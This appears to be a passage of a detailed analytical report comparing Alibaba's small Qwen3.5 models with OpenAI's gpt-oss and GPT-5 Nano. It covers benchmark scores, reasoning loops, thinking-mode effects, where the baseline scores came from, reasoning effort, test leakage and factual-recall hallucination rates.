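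*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tested all four small Qwen models and both gpt-oss models on a newer set of 1,440 problems about conclusions that new information can overturn. For example, learning that a bird is a penguin overturns the conclusion that it can fly. A program works out which claims still hold and checks the model's answer. The 4B solved 22.4% with thinking on. gpt-oss-20B solved 21.2% at high reasoning effort and 16.0% at medium, and gpt-oss-120B solved 29.0% at high. The 1.2-point gap between the 4B and gpt-oss-20B could be due to chance, but gpt-oss-120B's lead over the 4B is too large for that. The three models therefore rank in roughly the order that Alibaba's text table suggests.

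On the agent tests, GPT-5 mini is again the only OpenAI model available for comparison. On TAU2-Bench, the customer service test, the 4B scores 79.9, GPT-5 mini 69.8 and the 9B 79.1. The 4B also leads GPT-5 mini on VITA-Bench, 22.0 to 13.9, and is level with it on DeepPlanning. On BFCL-V4, the test of choosing software functions, the 4B scores 50.3, behind GPT-5 mini's 55.5 and far behind the 9B's 66.1.

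On images and video, the 4B scores below GPT-5 Nano only on SimpleVQA, by 43.4 to 46.0. That test requires a model to recall facts as well as recognize what is in the image. The 4B scores 7.8 points below the 9B's 51.2, as one would expect if the smaller model has less room to store facts.

The 4B's other leads hold up fairly well against OpenAI's figures. It is ahead on all five tests that OpenAI also ran, by margins from 2.0 points on MMMU to 8.1 on CharXiv. Artificial Analysis measured the 4B at 65.4 on MMMU-Pro, also above the 62.6 that OpenAI reports for GPT-5 Nano.

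On text benchmarks, the 4B had mixed results against GPT-5 Nano. By Alibaba's figures for the 4B and OpenAI's for GPT-5 Nano, the 4B leads by 5.0 points on GPQA Diamond and 33.6 on TAU2-Bench. It trails by 5.9 points on MultiChallenge and by 1.6 points, or about half a problem, on the February HMMT.

### The 2B

gpt-oss-120B outscores the 2B on all 20 text tests for which both have scores. The gap is smallest on C-Eval, at 3.0 points. C-Eval is also the only text test on which the 2B beats gpt-oss-20B, by 73.2 to 71.4. The 2B trails gpt-oss-120B by much more on science and maths, scoring 51.6 on GPQA (28.5 points behind) and 22.9 on the February HMMT (67.1 points behind).

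Its visual scores are surprisingly good by comparison:

| Group in the visual tables | Tests | 2B higher than GPT-5 Nano | Tied | 2B lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual maths and puzzles | 7 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| General questions about pictures | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Documents and text recognition | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Spatial | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Video | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Medical | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 1 | 9 |

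The four widest of the model's nine losses are on MMVU, MMMU, SimpleVQA and MMMU-Pro, where it has to combine what it sees with expert or factual knowledge. It trails by 14.5 points on MMVU and 6.9 on MMMU-Pro. It does much better when the answer is in the picture, leading by 23.9 points on OmniDocBench (copying out pages) and 13.6 on MMLongBench-Doc (long PDF files).

Some of the 2B's 20 wins over GPT-5 Nano are uncertain. Its lead on MedXpertQA-MM, the hardest of the medical tests, is 0.2 points. On CharXiv, the chart test, Alibaba reports 58.8 for the 2B and 50.1 for GPT-5 Nano, but OpenAI reports 62.7 for GPT-5 Nano. With OpenAI's score, the 2B trails by 3.9 points and its total becomes 19 wins, one tie and ten losses. However, GPT-5 Nano used a code-running tool in OpenAI's test, so it is unclear which model would win on equal terms. OpenAI has published no GPT-5 Nano scores for the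 other five document tests.

The 2B is much weaker than GPT-5 Nano at text tasks. It trails OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 Nano by 19.6 points on GPQA, 21.2 on MultiChallenge and 52.7 on the February HMMT. The exception is TAU2-Bench, where the 2B scored 48.8, slightly above GPT-5 Nano's 46.3.

Independent scores for the 2B are lower than Alibaba's. Design for Online's *Qwen3.5 2B (Reasoning)* (2026), a page that relays results from Artificial Analysis, lists 45.6% on GPQA Diamond, six points below Alibaba's figure, and 31.5% on IFBench, almost ten points below. Even with Alibaba's higher scores, the 2B is far behind both gpt-oss models on these tests.

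### The 0.8B

The 0.8B beats GPT-5 Nano on three document tests (MMLongBench-Doc, CC-OCR and OmniDocBench), two medical tests (SLAKE and PMC-VQA) and one spatial test (RefSpatialBench). It leads by 10.9 points on RefSpatialBench, which is a poor guide to general ability, and by 1.8 to 5.6 points on the other five. It is still unusual for a model this small to beat a commercial model on five tests, even narrowly.

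The 0.8B's win over GPT-5 Nano on OmniDocBench is doubtful. Alibaba reports 61.0 for the 0.8B and 55.9 for GPT-5 Nano, but an outside ranking by Nanonets lists GPT-5 Nano at 63.4.

The 0.8B trails both gpt-oss models on all 18 text tests they have in common. It scores 26.1 on LongBench v2, where guessing gets 25%, and 4.7 on AA-LCR, which isn't multiple choice.

The 0.8B's 11.9 on GPQA is stranger, because it is well below chance. Picking letters at random should get about 50 of the 198 questions right, and the 0.8B got about 24. Random guessing would score that low less than once in ten thousand attempts. The score doesn't seem to be a typing error in Alibaba's table, because Design for Online's *Qwen3.5 0.8B (Reasoning)* (2026) lists a similar 11.1% from Artificial Analysis.

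A model can score below the guessing level if it often gives no answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, explains how this happens with models that reason before answering. The tester limits how many tokens the model may write. If the model reaches the limit while still reasoning, the program stops it before it writes an answer. The marking program then finds no letter and gives no credit, even if the reasoning had already reached the right option.

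If unfinished answers are the only problem, the score is the share of questions the model finishes multiplied by its accuracy on those. The 0.8B's overall score of 11.9% would then mean that it finished about 48% of the questions if it only guessed on those, or about 30% if it got 40% of them right. On this explanation, it left at least half the questions unanswered.

Results with thinking off fit this. Design for Online's *Qwen3.5 0.8B (Non-reasoning)* (2026) lists 23.6% on the same test, about what guessing would score and twice the score with thinking on. Without the long reasoning, the model apparently answers almost every time but mostly guesses.

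This is still an inference, because Alibaba's tables don't show how many answers were unfinished. Some replies might also have contained an answer in a form that the marking program didn't recognise. Alibaba recommends telling the model to put its chosen letter in a labelled field, and a model that scores only 44.0 on IFEval's instructions about form could easily get that wrong.

### Reasoning loops

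A common reason for unfinished answers is a loop, in which the model keeps repeating the same reasoning. The 2B's model card warns that in thinking mode the model is "more prone to entering thinking loops" than other Qwen3.5 models, which may keep it from finishing. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 0.8B*, a copy of the smallest model's card, has the same warning about the 0.8B. They can't both be the most prone, so the warnings probably mean that both loop more than the 4B and 9B. Neither card connects the loops to any benchmark score.

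This problem is unsurprising in the smallest models, given research on other models. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested several open reasoning models on problems from the AIME maths contest. Within a model family, smaller models looped more, and most models looped more on harder problems. Looping was also worse at low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. With little randomness, a model that has started repeating itself tends to keep choosing the same words.

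Alibaba ran its text tests on the 2B and 0.8B at a fairly high temperature of 1.0 and with a penalty on tokens the model had already used. Both settings should reduce looping, but the warnings on the cards apply to Alibaba's recommended settings, so some loops evidently remain. Alibaba suggests raising the penalty if a model keeps repeating itself, though this can make the model mix languages and perform slightly worse.

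An experiment in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) shows how much loops can lower the 0.8B's score. Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 the model's parameters and asked it to make the model better at maths by editing them directly, without training. Claude could test its edits on a small number of practice problems. The edits it chose made the model's choice of words more random and changed how likely it was to write "Wait" and to end its reasoning.

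The 0.8B model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%, depending on how much practice Claude had. The extra randomness alone raised it to only about 21–22%. Edits to Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, didn't help. Since the edits to the 0.8B taught it no maths, it must already have been able to solve many of the problems it was failing.

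Kundu was repeating work by Takehi and colleagues, who had used GPT-6 Astra to edit the same model. After their edit, the share of answers that hit the token limit fell from 93.0% to 33.1%, and the MATH-500 score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. This is quite convincing evidence that loops lower maths scores, but it doesn't prove that they caused the 11.9 on GPQA, because neither Kundu nor Takehi's group tested GPQA and their settings differed from Alibaba's. In Kundu's tests, the unedited 0.8B scored 22.2% on IFEval, about half of Alibaba's 44.0.

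The problem also affects the 4B to some extent. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers another developer's language model and uses the 4B for comparison, reports that the 4B never stopped reasoning on a noticeable share of prompts. Without a limit, its benchmark scores were close to zero, so the testers forced it to stop reasoning after 32,000 tokens. They suspected that Alibaba had given its smallest models too little reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, but they had no firm explanation.

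The 2B used the most tokens on Artificial Analysis' set of benchmarks, about 390 million. The 9B used about 260 million and scored twice as high. Loops would explain why the weaker model wrote so much more, although the total doesn't show how many of its answers looped.

### Thinking on and thinking off

Thinking is off by default in the 2B and 0.8B, so people who run them without changing the settings won't get the scores in Alibaba's main comparison. Alibaba published results for both settings on some tests:

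| Test | 2B, thinking off | 2B, thinking on | 0.8B, thinking off | 0.8B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 55.3 | 66.5 | 29.7 | 42.3 |
| C-Eval | 65.2 | 73.2 | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| MMMLU | 56.9 | 63.1 | 34.1 | 44.3 |
| IFEval | 61.2 | 78.6 | 52.1 | 44.0 |
| ERQA | 33.0 | 43.8 | 23.8 | 34.5 |
| MMLongBench-Doc | 38.8 | 45.4 | 28.1 | 33.6 |
| OCRBench | 85.4 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 74.5 |
| OmniDocBench 1.5 | 80.9 | 79.8 | 70.6 | 61.0 |

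Thinking helps both models on general-knowledge questions. The 0.8B gains 12.6 points on MMLU-Pro, so it must finish its reasoning often enough there for thinking to raise its score. If loops explain its GPQA score, they are probably much more common on GPQA than on MMLU-Pro, because GPQA's questions are harder.

Thinking raises the 2B model's IFEval score by 17.4 points but lowers the 0.8B model's by 8.1. Unfinished replies could explain the drop as well, since a reply that never arrives can't follow an instruction about its length or wording.

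Both models read text in images better with thinking off. The task is mostly copying, so long reasoning helps little and gives the model more chances to make mistakes. With thinking off, the 0.8B's OmniDocBench score rises by 9.6 points to 70.6, above even Nanonets' figure for GPT-5 Nano. It also overtakes GPT-5 Nano on OCRBench but falls behind on MMLongBench-Doc, where the model has to find and combine information.

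Larger models seem to gain more from thinking when they answer hard science questions. In Artificial Analysis' GPQA Diamond results, turning thinking on raises the 4B's score from 71.2% to 77% and the 2B's from 43.8% to 45.6%, but lowers the 0.8B's from 23.6% to 11.1%.

### Which abilities shrink fastest

Contest maths scores fall faster with model size than any others in the tables. On the February HMMT, the 9B scores 83.2, the 4B 74.0 and the 2B 22.9, so most of the drop is between the 4B and the 2B. The pattern is the same on the November contest, where they score 82.9, 76.8 and 19.6. Alibaba lists no score for the 0.8B on either contest.

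When problems take many steps, a slightly higher error rate per step could produce a large drop in score like this one. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and one mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will solve 74% of such problems, but at 95% it will solve only 21%. This is only an illustration, because real models sometimes notice and correct their mistakes.

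Size may not explain the entire drop. If the 2B often loops on hard problems, some of its missing points come from unfinished answers, and better training might recover them. But Alibaba's previous generation had a similar drop on the February contest, from 57.5 for Qwen3-4B-2507 to 10.2 for Qwen3-1.7B.

The smaller models also score lower on other tasks with many steps. On AA-LCR, scores fall from 57.0 for the 4B to 25.6 for the 2B and 4.7 for the 0.8B. In the same order, the models score 51.1, 26.1 and 8.2 on PolyMATH, and 79.9, 48.8 and 11.6 on TAU2-Bench.

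Text recognition scores drop much less as the models get smaller. On OCRBench, the 4B scores 85.0 and the 2B scores 84.5, which is 4.7 points below the 9B. The 0.8B scores 79.1 with thinking off. The smallest models therefore lose fairly little accuracy in a phone app that reads receipts or signs, but there is a strong case for using the 4B or the 9B in a maths tutor.

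## Were the models tested on equal terms?

Alibaba didn't compare all the models under the same conditions, but the known differences don't consistently favour its own models. At least four of the gpt-oss-120B scores in its table of text benchmarks appear to come from other organisations' tests, all run at high reasoning effort. On the one visual maths test where Alibaba explains its prompts, its prompting rule favours the rival models. Alibaba doesn't say how it got most of the other OpenAI scores.

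### What Alibaba disclosed

For most tasks in thinking mode, Qwen recommends running the models with a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95, which control the randomness of the output, and a presence penalty of 1.5, which discourages repetition. For precise coding tasks, it recommends lowering the temperature to 0.6 and removing the penalty.

Suppose a model gives four possible next tokens probabilities of 60%, 30%, 6% and 4%. A temperature of 1.0 leaves those probabilities unchanged, while a temperature of 0.6 raises the most likely token's probability to 74%. With top-p at 0.95, the model keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches at least 95%, so at a temperature of 1.0 it drops the fourth.

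Qwen also suggests allowing 32,768 output tokens for most questions and 81,920 for benchmarks of very hard maths or programming problems. The gpt-oss models need a high output limit too. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20B averages more than 20,000 reasoning tokens per AIME problem.

The model card leaves out several things that a reader would need to judge the comparison:

- the reasoning effort of the OpenAI models
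- the settings and output limits for the rival models
- the number of times each model took each test
- the margins of error
- the source of each baseline, meaning a rival's score printed beside the new model's.

Only one of the notes under the text table mentions treating all the models alike. It is about corrections to the airline tasks in TAU2-Bench, and the table has no scores for OpenAI's models on that test.

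### Where the gpt-oss-120B scores come from

Some of the missing sources can be worked out, because the same scores appear elsewhere:

| Test | gpt-oss-120B in Alibaba's table | Same score elsewhere | Different score elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 80.1 | OpenAI | 78.2, Artificial Analysis |
| MMLU-Pro | 80.8 | Artificial Analysis | – |
| IFBench | 69.0 | Artificial Analysis | – |
| AA-LCR | 50.7 | Artificial Analysis | – |
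| HMMT February 2025 | 90.0 | Balunovic and colleagues | – |
| LiveCodeBench | 82.7 | – | 87.8, Artificial Analysis |
| MMMLU | 78.2 | – | 81.3, OpenAI |

The GPQA Diamond score for gpt-oss-120B in Alibaba's table is the one OpenAI published for high effort without tools. The table's score for gpt-oss-20B, 71.5, also matches OpenAI's, so Alibaba almost certainly copied both. OpenAI scored only one attempt at each question. Letting gpt-oss-120B use tools would have added only 0.8 points.

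The scores attributed to Artificial Analysis in this table come from two sites that republish benchmark results. Design for Online's *OpenAI* credits its figures to Artificial Analysis. LLMBase's *gpt-oss-120b (high) vs. Qwen3.5 4B (Reasoning)* lists the same scores, labeled as high effort, without naming a source. Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark* and *IFBench Benchmark* both state that the firm runs these tests itself, and its *Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss models* (2025) says its results for the two models came from their high modes.

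Three exact matches are unlikely to be luck. If Alibaba had run its own tests and each score could have fallen anywhere within a two-point range, the chance of each match would have been about one in 20, and of all three together about one in 8,000. The match on HMMT is weaker evidence, because 90.0 is exactly 27 problems out of 30 and two testers could easily both get that score.

When two scores were available, Alibaba didn't always choose the one that favored its own model. For gpt-oss-120B on GPQA Diamond, it used OpenAI's 80.1 instead of Artificial Analysis's 78.2, which reduced the 9B's lead from 3.5 points to 1.6. But its scores for the model on LiveCodeBench and MMMLU are lower than those published elsewhere. Alibaba may have run those two tests itself.

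### Comparing scores from different testers

Copying published scores is common and saves money, but the models being compared may have been tested with different prompts, output limits and marking programs. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis tested the same model at the same reasoning effort on the same 198 GPQA Diamond questions, and their results differ by 1.9 points, which is more than Qwen3.5-9B's lead.

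Scores for the same model can differ much more between evaluations. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025), an outside evaluation, measured gpt-oss-120B at 66% on the general-knowledge exam MMLU and gpt-oss-20B at 69%. OpenAI reports 90.0% and 85.3% at high effort, and 85.9% and 80.4% at low effort. The smaller model's lead in the outside evaluation is more likely due to a fault in the test set-up than to a real advantage, since OpenAI found the larger model ahead at every effort level. Alibaba's table also lists gpt-oss-120B at 91.0 on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the same exam, close to OpenAI's figure. The outside evaluation presents the smaller model's lead as a challenge to the usual rule that larger models do better.

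The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. Willison reproduced an Artificial Analysis chart comparing gpt-oss-120B on 11 hosting services, with 32 runs of AIME 2025 on each. The median score was 93.3% on eight of them, 90.0% on Parasail, 83.3% on Google Vertex and 80.0% on Amazon. The contest has 30 problems, so the best and worst services were four problems apart on what was supposed to be the same model. Two of the services at 93.3%, Groq and Azure, had scored lower in an earlier version of the chart, so at least some of the faults could be fixed. Amazon's 80.0% equals OpenAI's own score for medium effort, so Amazon may have been running the model at that level, though the match could be a coincidence.

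Qwen measured some of gpt-oss-120B's scores itself, but doesn't say whether it ran the model on its own machines or through a hosting service. The choice matters most for maths and coding, where gpt-oss-120B relies on long reasoning.

Using one tester for both models removes many of these problems. Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 9B (Reasoning)* republishes Artificial Analysis's scores for the 9B, although it drops a decimal point and prints the GPQA Diamond score of 80.6% as 806%. Three of the tests are also in Alibaba's table:

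| Test | Qwen3.5-9B, Artificial Analysis | gpt-oss-120B, Artificial Analysis | 9B's lead, one tester | 9B's lead, Alibaba's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 80.6 | 78.2 | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| IFBench | 66.7 | 69.0 | −2.3 | −4.5 |
| AA-LCR | 59.0 | 50.7 | +8.3 | +12.3 |

The same model wins each test either way. The 9B does slightly better than in Alibaba's table on the first two tests and worse on AA-LCR, where its lead shrinks by a third. With 100 questions and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, the 95% range for the smaller lead is −1.4 to +18.0 points. The 9B is still probably better at reasoning across long documents, but the AA-LCR result alone is no longer enough to rule out luck.

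These results give little sign that Alibaba inflated the 9B's scores. On MMMU-Pro, Artificial Analysis measured the 9B at 69.2, less than a point below Alibaba's 70.1. The gap is larger for the 4B on IFBench, where LLMBase lists 52.0 and Alibaba lists 59.2, a difference of about 21 questions.

### How much reasoning effort matters

On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI measured gpt-oss-120B at 67.1% with low effort, 73.1% with medium and 80.1% with high. The model answered about 14 more questions correctly with high effort than with medium. If Alibaba had copied the medium score, the 9B's lead would have been 8.6 points instead of 1.6.

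A tester sets the level by putting a line such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's message. It is therefore easy to test the model at the wrong level by mistake, and the effect on some benchmarks is large. LLMBase's *Model Comparison* lists low-effort scores for several tests in Alibaba's table:

| Test | gpt-oss-120B, low effort | gpt-oss-120B, high effort | Gain | Qwen3.5-9B, from Alibaba |
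|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 77.5 | 80.8 | 3.3 | 82.5 |
| AA-LCR | 43.7 | 50.7 | 7.0 | 63.0 |
| IFBench | 58.3 | 69.0 | 10.7 | 64.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 70.7 | 87.8 | 17.1 | 65.6 |

Reasoning effort matters least on MMLU-Pro, where a model mostly needs to know the answer. It changes which model wins on IFBench, where Qwen3.5-9B would beat gpt-oss-120B at low effort but loses to it at high effort.

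The LiveCodeBench row supports the earlier finding that gpt-oss-120B is the better programmer. Even at low effort, it scores about five points higher than the 9B with thinking on. However, LLMBase's figures may come from an easier set of problems, since its high-effort score for gpt-oss-120B is 5.1 points above Alibaba's. If so, gpt-oss-120B at low effort could be level with the 9B.

The only comparable setting for Qwen3.5-9B is thinking on or off. Comparing it in thinking mode with gpt-oss-120B at high effort is reasonable if the goal is to compare the best each can do. Anyone who runs gpt-oss-120B at medium effort for faster answers should expect lower scores than those in Alibaba's table.

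Effort makes an even bigger difference to GPT-5 Nano. Dataconomy's *GPT-5 nano (minimal)* and Dataconomy's *GPT-5 nano (medium)* republish these scores from Artificial Analysis:

| Test | GPT-5 Nano, minimal effort | GPT-5 Nano, medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 42.8 | 67.0 |
| IFBench | 32.5 | 65.9 |
| AA-LCR | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 78.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 47.0 | 76.3 |

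At minimal reasoning effort, GPT-5 Nano would score lower than Qwen3.5-2B on GPQA Diamond. Alibaba doesn't seem to have used that setting to favor its own models in its visual table, where most of the GPT-5 Nano scores match those Alibaba had earlier published for high effort.

The medium scores also help compare GPT-5 Nano with the 9B on text tasks, a comparison Alibaba left out. On IFBench, Artificial Analysis puts GPT-5 Nano at 65.9 and the 9B at 66.7, effectively a tie. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 Nano scores 76.3, compared with 65.6 for the 9B in Alibaba's table. GPT-5 Nano still leads after subtracting 5.1 points in case Artificial Analysis's problems were easier, so it is probably better than the 9B at contest-style programming, even at its default effort.

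### The prompt rule on MathVision

On MathVision, Alibaba gave its own models one fixed prompt, which asked them to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. It ran the other models with and without the box requirement and reported each one's higher score.

This rule favours the rivals in two ways. A model that handles the box badly gets a second chance without it. The better of two scores also tends to be a little too high, because a model's results vary from run to run. If each score typically varies by one point around the same average, the better one will be about 0.6 points above it.

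The 9B probably lost little by having only one prompt, since Qwen recommends that wording for maths problems and may well have trained the model on it. The difference in prompts can't have caused the 9B's 16.7-point lead over GPT-5 Nano. If anything, the lead would have been slightly wider if every model had been given only one prompt.

Qwen doesn't describe such a rule for any other test. If the rivals also had to put multiple-choice answers in the labelled field that Qwen recommends, and did so less reliably, they could have lost marks for correct answers.

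### Leaked questions and training for the test

Leakage can affect any benchmark with public questions, not only contest maths, and identical settings don't make up for it.

A small leak of test questions into the training data could affect a score as much as the differences in settings. Suppose a model can solve 75% of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions unaided but has also memorised the answers to 20 of them. It would have got about 15 of those 20 right anyway, so the leak adds about five correct answers, or 2.5 points, which is more than the 9B's lead over gpt-oss-120B.

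Developers can also raise a model's score by training it on many similar exercises, without using any of the test's own questions. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected this when models did well on IFEval but badly on IFBench.

Balunovic and colleagues found their largest sign of leakage on AIME in an earlier Alibaba model, the preview version of QwQ-32B. Their results and those of Pyatkin and colleagues date from 2025, before Qwen3.5-9B existed, so they are evidence about how such models can go wrong, not about Qwen3.5-9B.

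The 9B had more opportunity to see the questions than gpt-oss-120B, whose knowledge cutoff is June 2024. At least four English-language tests in Alibaba's text table came out after that date and before Alibaba released the 9B in March 2026: LongBench v2, OJBench, IFBench and AA-LCR. Despite its later release, the 9B leads on only two of these, LongBench v2 and AA-LCR, and trails on OJBench and IFBench.

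Age is a particular problem for MMLU-Pro, where the 9B has the small lead with the firmest statistical support. Artificial Analysis has dropped MMLU-Pro from its combined index, along with AIME 2025 and one other test, because the best models were nearing full marks. DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* gives leaked test questions as one possible reason for those high scores. MMLU-Pro has enough questions to measure the 9B's lead precisely, but the scores can't show whether the 9B knows more or had seen more of the questions.

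Researchers could check directly whether Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-120B memorised the test questions, because both models are open-weight. They could give a model the first half of a question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. They could also rewrite the questions so that the answers change, then compare the scores. A model that memorised the old answers instead of learning the subject should do worse on the new version.

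## Do independent tests agree, and how do these models rank now?

Independent results mostly match Alibaba's on individual tests, but they don't put Qwen3.5-9B ahead of gpt-oss-120B overall. In March 2026, the 9B scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point less than gpt-oss-120B and about five more than GPT-5 Nano. Artificial Analysis also found that the 9B was weaker at factual recall, which Alibaba's tables don't show. The 9B answered 14.7% of the recall questions correctly, compared with 21.5% for gpt-oss-120B and 18.3% for GPT-5 Nano. Newer small models from both Alibaba and OpenAI now score far higher than all three.

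### The Intelligence Index in March 2026

Version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, in use that March, combined ten benchmarks, all run by Artificial Analysis, into one score. The firm lists them in *AA-Omniscience*, its results page for one of the ten. Four appear in earlier sections of this report, namely GPQA Diamond, IFBench, AA-LCR and the telecoms part of TAU2-Bench. The other six cover factual recall, very hard expert questions, scientific programming, research-level physics, command-line jobs and office work.

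| Model | Intelligence Index | GPQA Diamond | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 33 | 78.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking on | 32 | 80.6 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, thinking on | 27 | 77.1 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 27 | 67.6 | 67.6 |

Artificial Analysis published the Qwen scores on 5 March, including 16 for the 2B and 9 for the 0.8B. Six days later, its *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reported 33 for gpt-oss-120B. LLMBase lists that score as 33.3, so the gap between the 9B and gpt-oss-120B is between 0.8 and 1.8 points, which is too small to be a reason to prefer either model.

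The GPT-5 Nano figures come from Design for Online, which credits Artificial Analysis but doesn't state the reasoning effort. The effort was probably high, because Dataconomy lists slightly lower scores for medium effort, including 25.9 on the index.

No other developer's model with fewer than ten billion parameters came close to the 9B. The next best, Falcon-H1R-7B and NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, scored 16 and 15. The 9B also scored well above gpt-oss-20B, which scored about 24 in Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). Even the 4B scored higher than gpt-oss-20B.

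On MMMU-Pro, an image test, the firm scored the 9B at 69.2%, close to Alibaba's figure. Qwen3 VL 8B, an older Alibaba vision model of similar size, got 56.6%. The gap between the firm's and Alibaba's results was larger for the 0.8B, which the firm scored at 25.8%, 5.4 points below Alibaba's figure.

No hosting service offered the small Qwen models when Artificial Analysis published these results, so the firm presumably downloaded the models and ran them itself. If so, the hosting faults that lowered some of gpt-oss-120B's results did not affect the 9B's scores.

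Two other independent tests are consistent with this order. The 9B beats GPT-5 Nano in the Nanonets document ranking, and gpt-oss-120B beats the 4B on ArgGYM's reasoning problems.

### Different strengths behind similar scores

Two models can have nearly the same index score and be good at different things. The 4B and GPT-5 Nano are a clear example, and the 4B's results also show which parts of the index suit the small Qwen models:

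| Test | What the model has to do | Qwen3.5-4B | GPT-5 Nano | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU2-Bench, telecoms | guide a customer through a technical fault | 92.1 | 36.5 | 65.8 |
| AA-LCR | reason across several long documents | 55.7 | 41.7 | 50.7 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | do jobs through a command line | 18.2 | 12.1 | 23.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | answer very hard expert questions | 7.8 | 8.2 | 18.5 |
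| SciCode | write code for scientific research | 16.1 | 36.6 | 38.9 |
| Intelligence Index | | 27.1 | 26.8 | 33.3 |

The 4B leads GPT-5 Nano by 55.6 points on the telecoms test but by only 0.3 on the index. If the telecoms test makes up even 1% of the index, the 4B would rank below GPT-5 Nano without it. The 4B is therefore a stronger choice for a customer service agent than the index suggests, while GPT-5 Nano is probably the better choice for programming.

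SciCode has 288 subproblems, so the 4B's deficit of more than 20 points is too large to be luck. This gap adds to the evidence from LiveCodeBench and OJBench that coding is the small Qwen models' main weakness against OpenAI's. SciCode's problems come from real laboratory work in 16 sciences rather than from programming contests, so the weakness is less likely to be limited to contest puzzles.

### How AA-Omniscience tests knowledge

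AA-Omniscience measures how many factual questions a model answers correctly and how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An expert in the field should know the answer to each one, but few other people would. A program based on a language model wrote the questions from authoritative sources, removed ambiguous ones, and tested the rest on leading models to make sure they were hard (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*).

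The model gets no search tool, no documents and no list of options. The instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident, because giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then puts each reply into one of four classes. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place:

- "24.8" is correct
- "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but not precise enough
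- "28.0" is incorrect
- "I'm not certain of the exact value" counts as not attempted.

Artificial Analysis reports three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets fully right. The hallucination rate is

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

so it leaves the correct answers out altogether. It measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The third figure, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It runs from −100 to 100.

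Out of every 100 questions, Qwen3.5-9B gets about 15 right and 70 wrong. On the other 15 it gives a partial answer or none. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 85 questions it didn't get right, which is 70 ÷ 85, or 82%. Its Omniscience Index is the number right minus the number wrong, about 15 − 70, or −55 (−56 without rounding).

Under these rules, an answer raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Excluding partial answers, about 17% of the 9B's answers were right, so it would have scored much better by declining to answer more often.

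### Which model knows more, and which guesses more

Artificial Analysis published accuracy and hallucination rates for all three models on the same version of the test. The other columns follow from those two figures:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano, high effort | 18.3% | 46.0% | 35.7% | 56.3% | −28 |
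| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 21.5% | 71.6% | 6.9% | 91.2% | −50 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.7% | 70.4% | 15.0% | 82.4% | −56 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 12.8% | 69.6% | 17.7% | 79.7% | −57 |
| gpt-oss-20B, high effort | 15.5% | 79.5% | 5.0% | 94.1% | −64 |

gpt-oss-120B knows the most. It got 411 more questions right than the 9B, a lead of 6.8 points. The 95% range for that lead is 5.5 to 8.2 points, even if the two models' results are uncorrelated. GPT-5 Nano also got significantly more right than the 9B.

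This seems to contradict Alibaba's table, in which the 9B beats gpt-oss-120B on all five knowledge and science tests. The question format may explain the difference. Alibaba's five tests are mostly multiple-choice, so a model can recognise the right option or rule out the others by reasoning. AA-Omniscience offers no options, and a model that never learned the heating value of coal coke can't work it out by reasoning. The 9B's leads on exams such as MMLU-Pro are therefore poor evidence that it has memorised more facts than gpt-oss-120B.

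Leaked questions are also less of a concern here than on the older exams, because Artificial Analysis has published only some of its questions. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which covers a later version of the test, reports that 86 models scored on average only 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, so there is no sign that models in general had learned the public answers.

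The 9B has a lower hallucination rate than gpt-oss-120B because it more often holds back when it can't answer fully. But among answers marked either right or wrong, 83% of the 9B's were wrong, compared with 77% of gpt-oss-120B's and 72% of GPT-5 Nano's. The questions were chosen to be difficult, so all three models would be wrong much less often on everyday questions.

GPT-5 Nano is the best of the three on this test because it declines to answer more than a third of the questions. That is useful in a model with a search tool, which can look up an answer instead of guessing. Jackson and colleagues make the same point about Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, which combined low accuracy with a hallucination rate of only 26%. They considered gpt-oss-120B unsuitable for work that depends on factual accuracy, and the 9B's lower Omniscience Index gives no reason to treat it differently.

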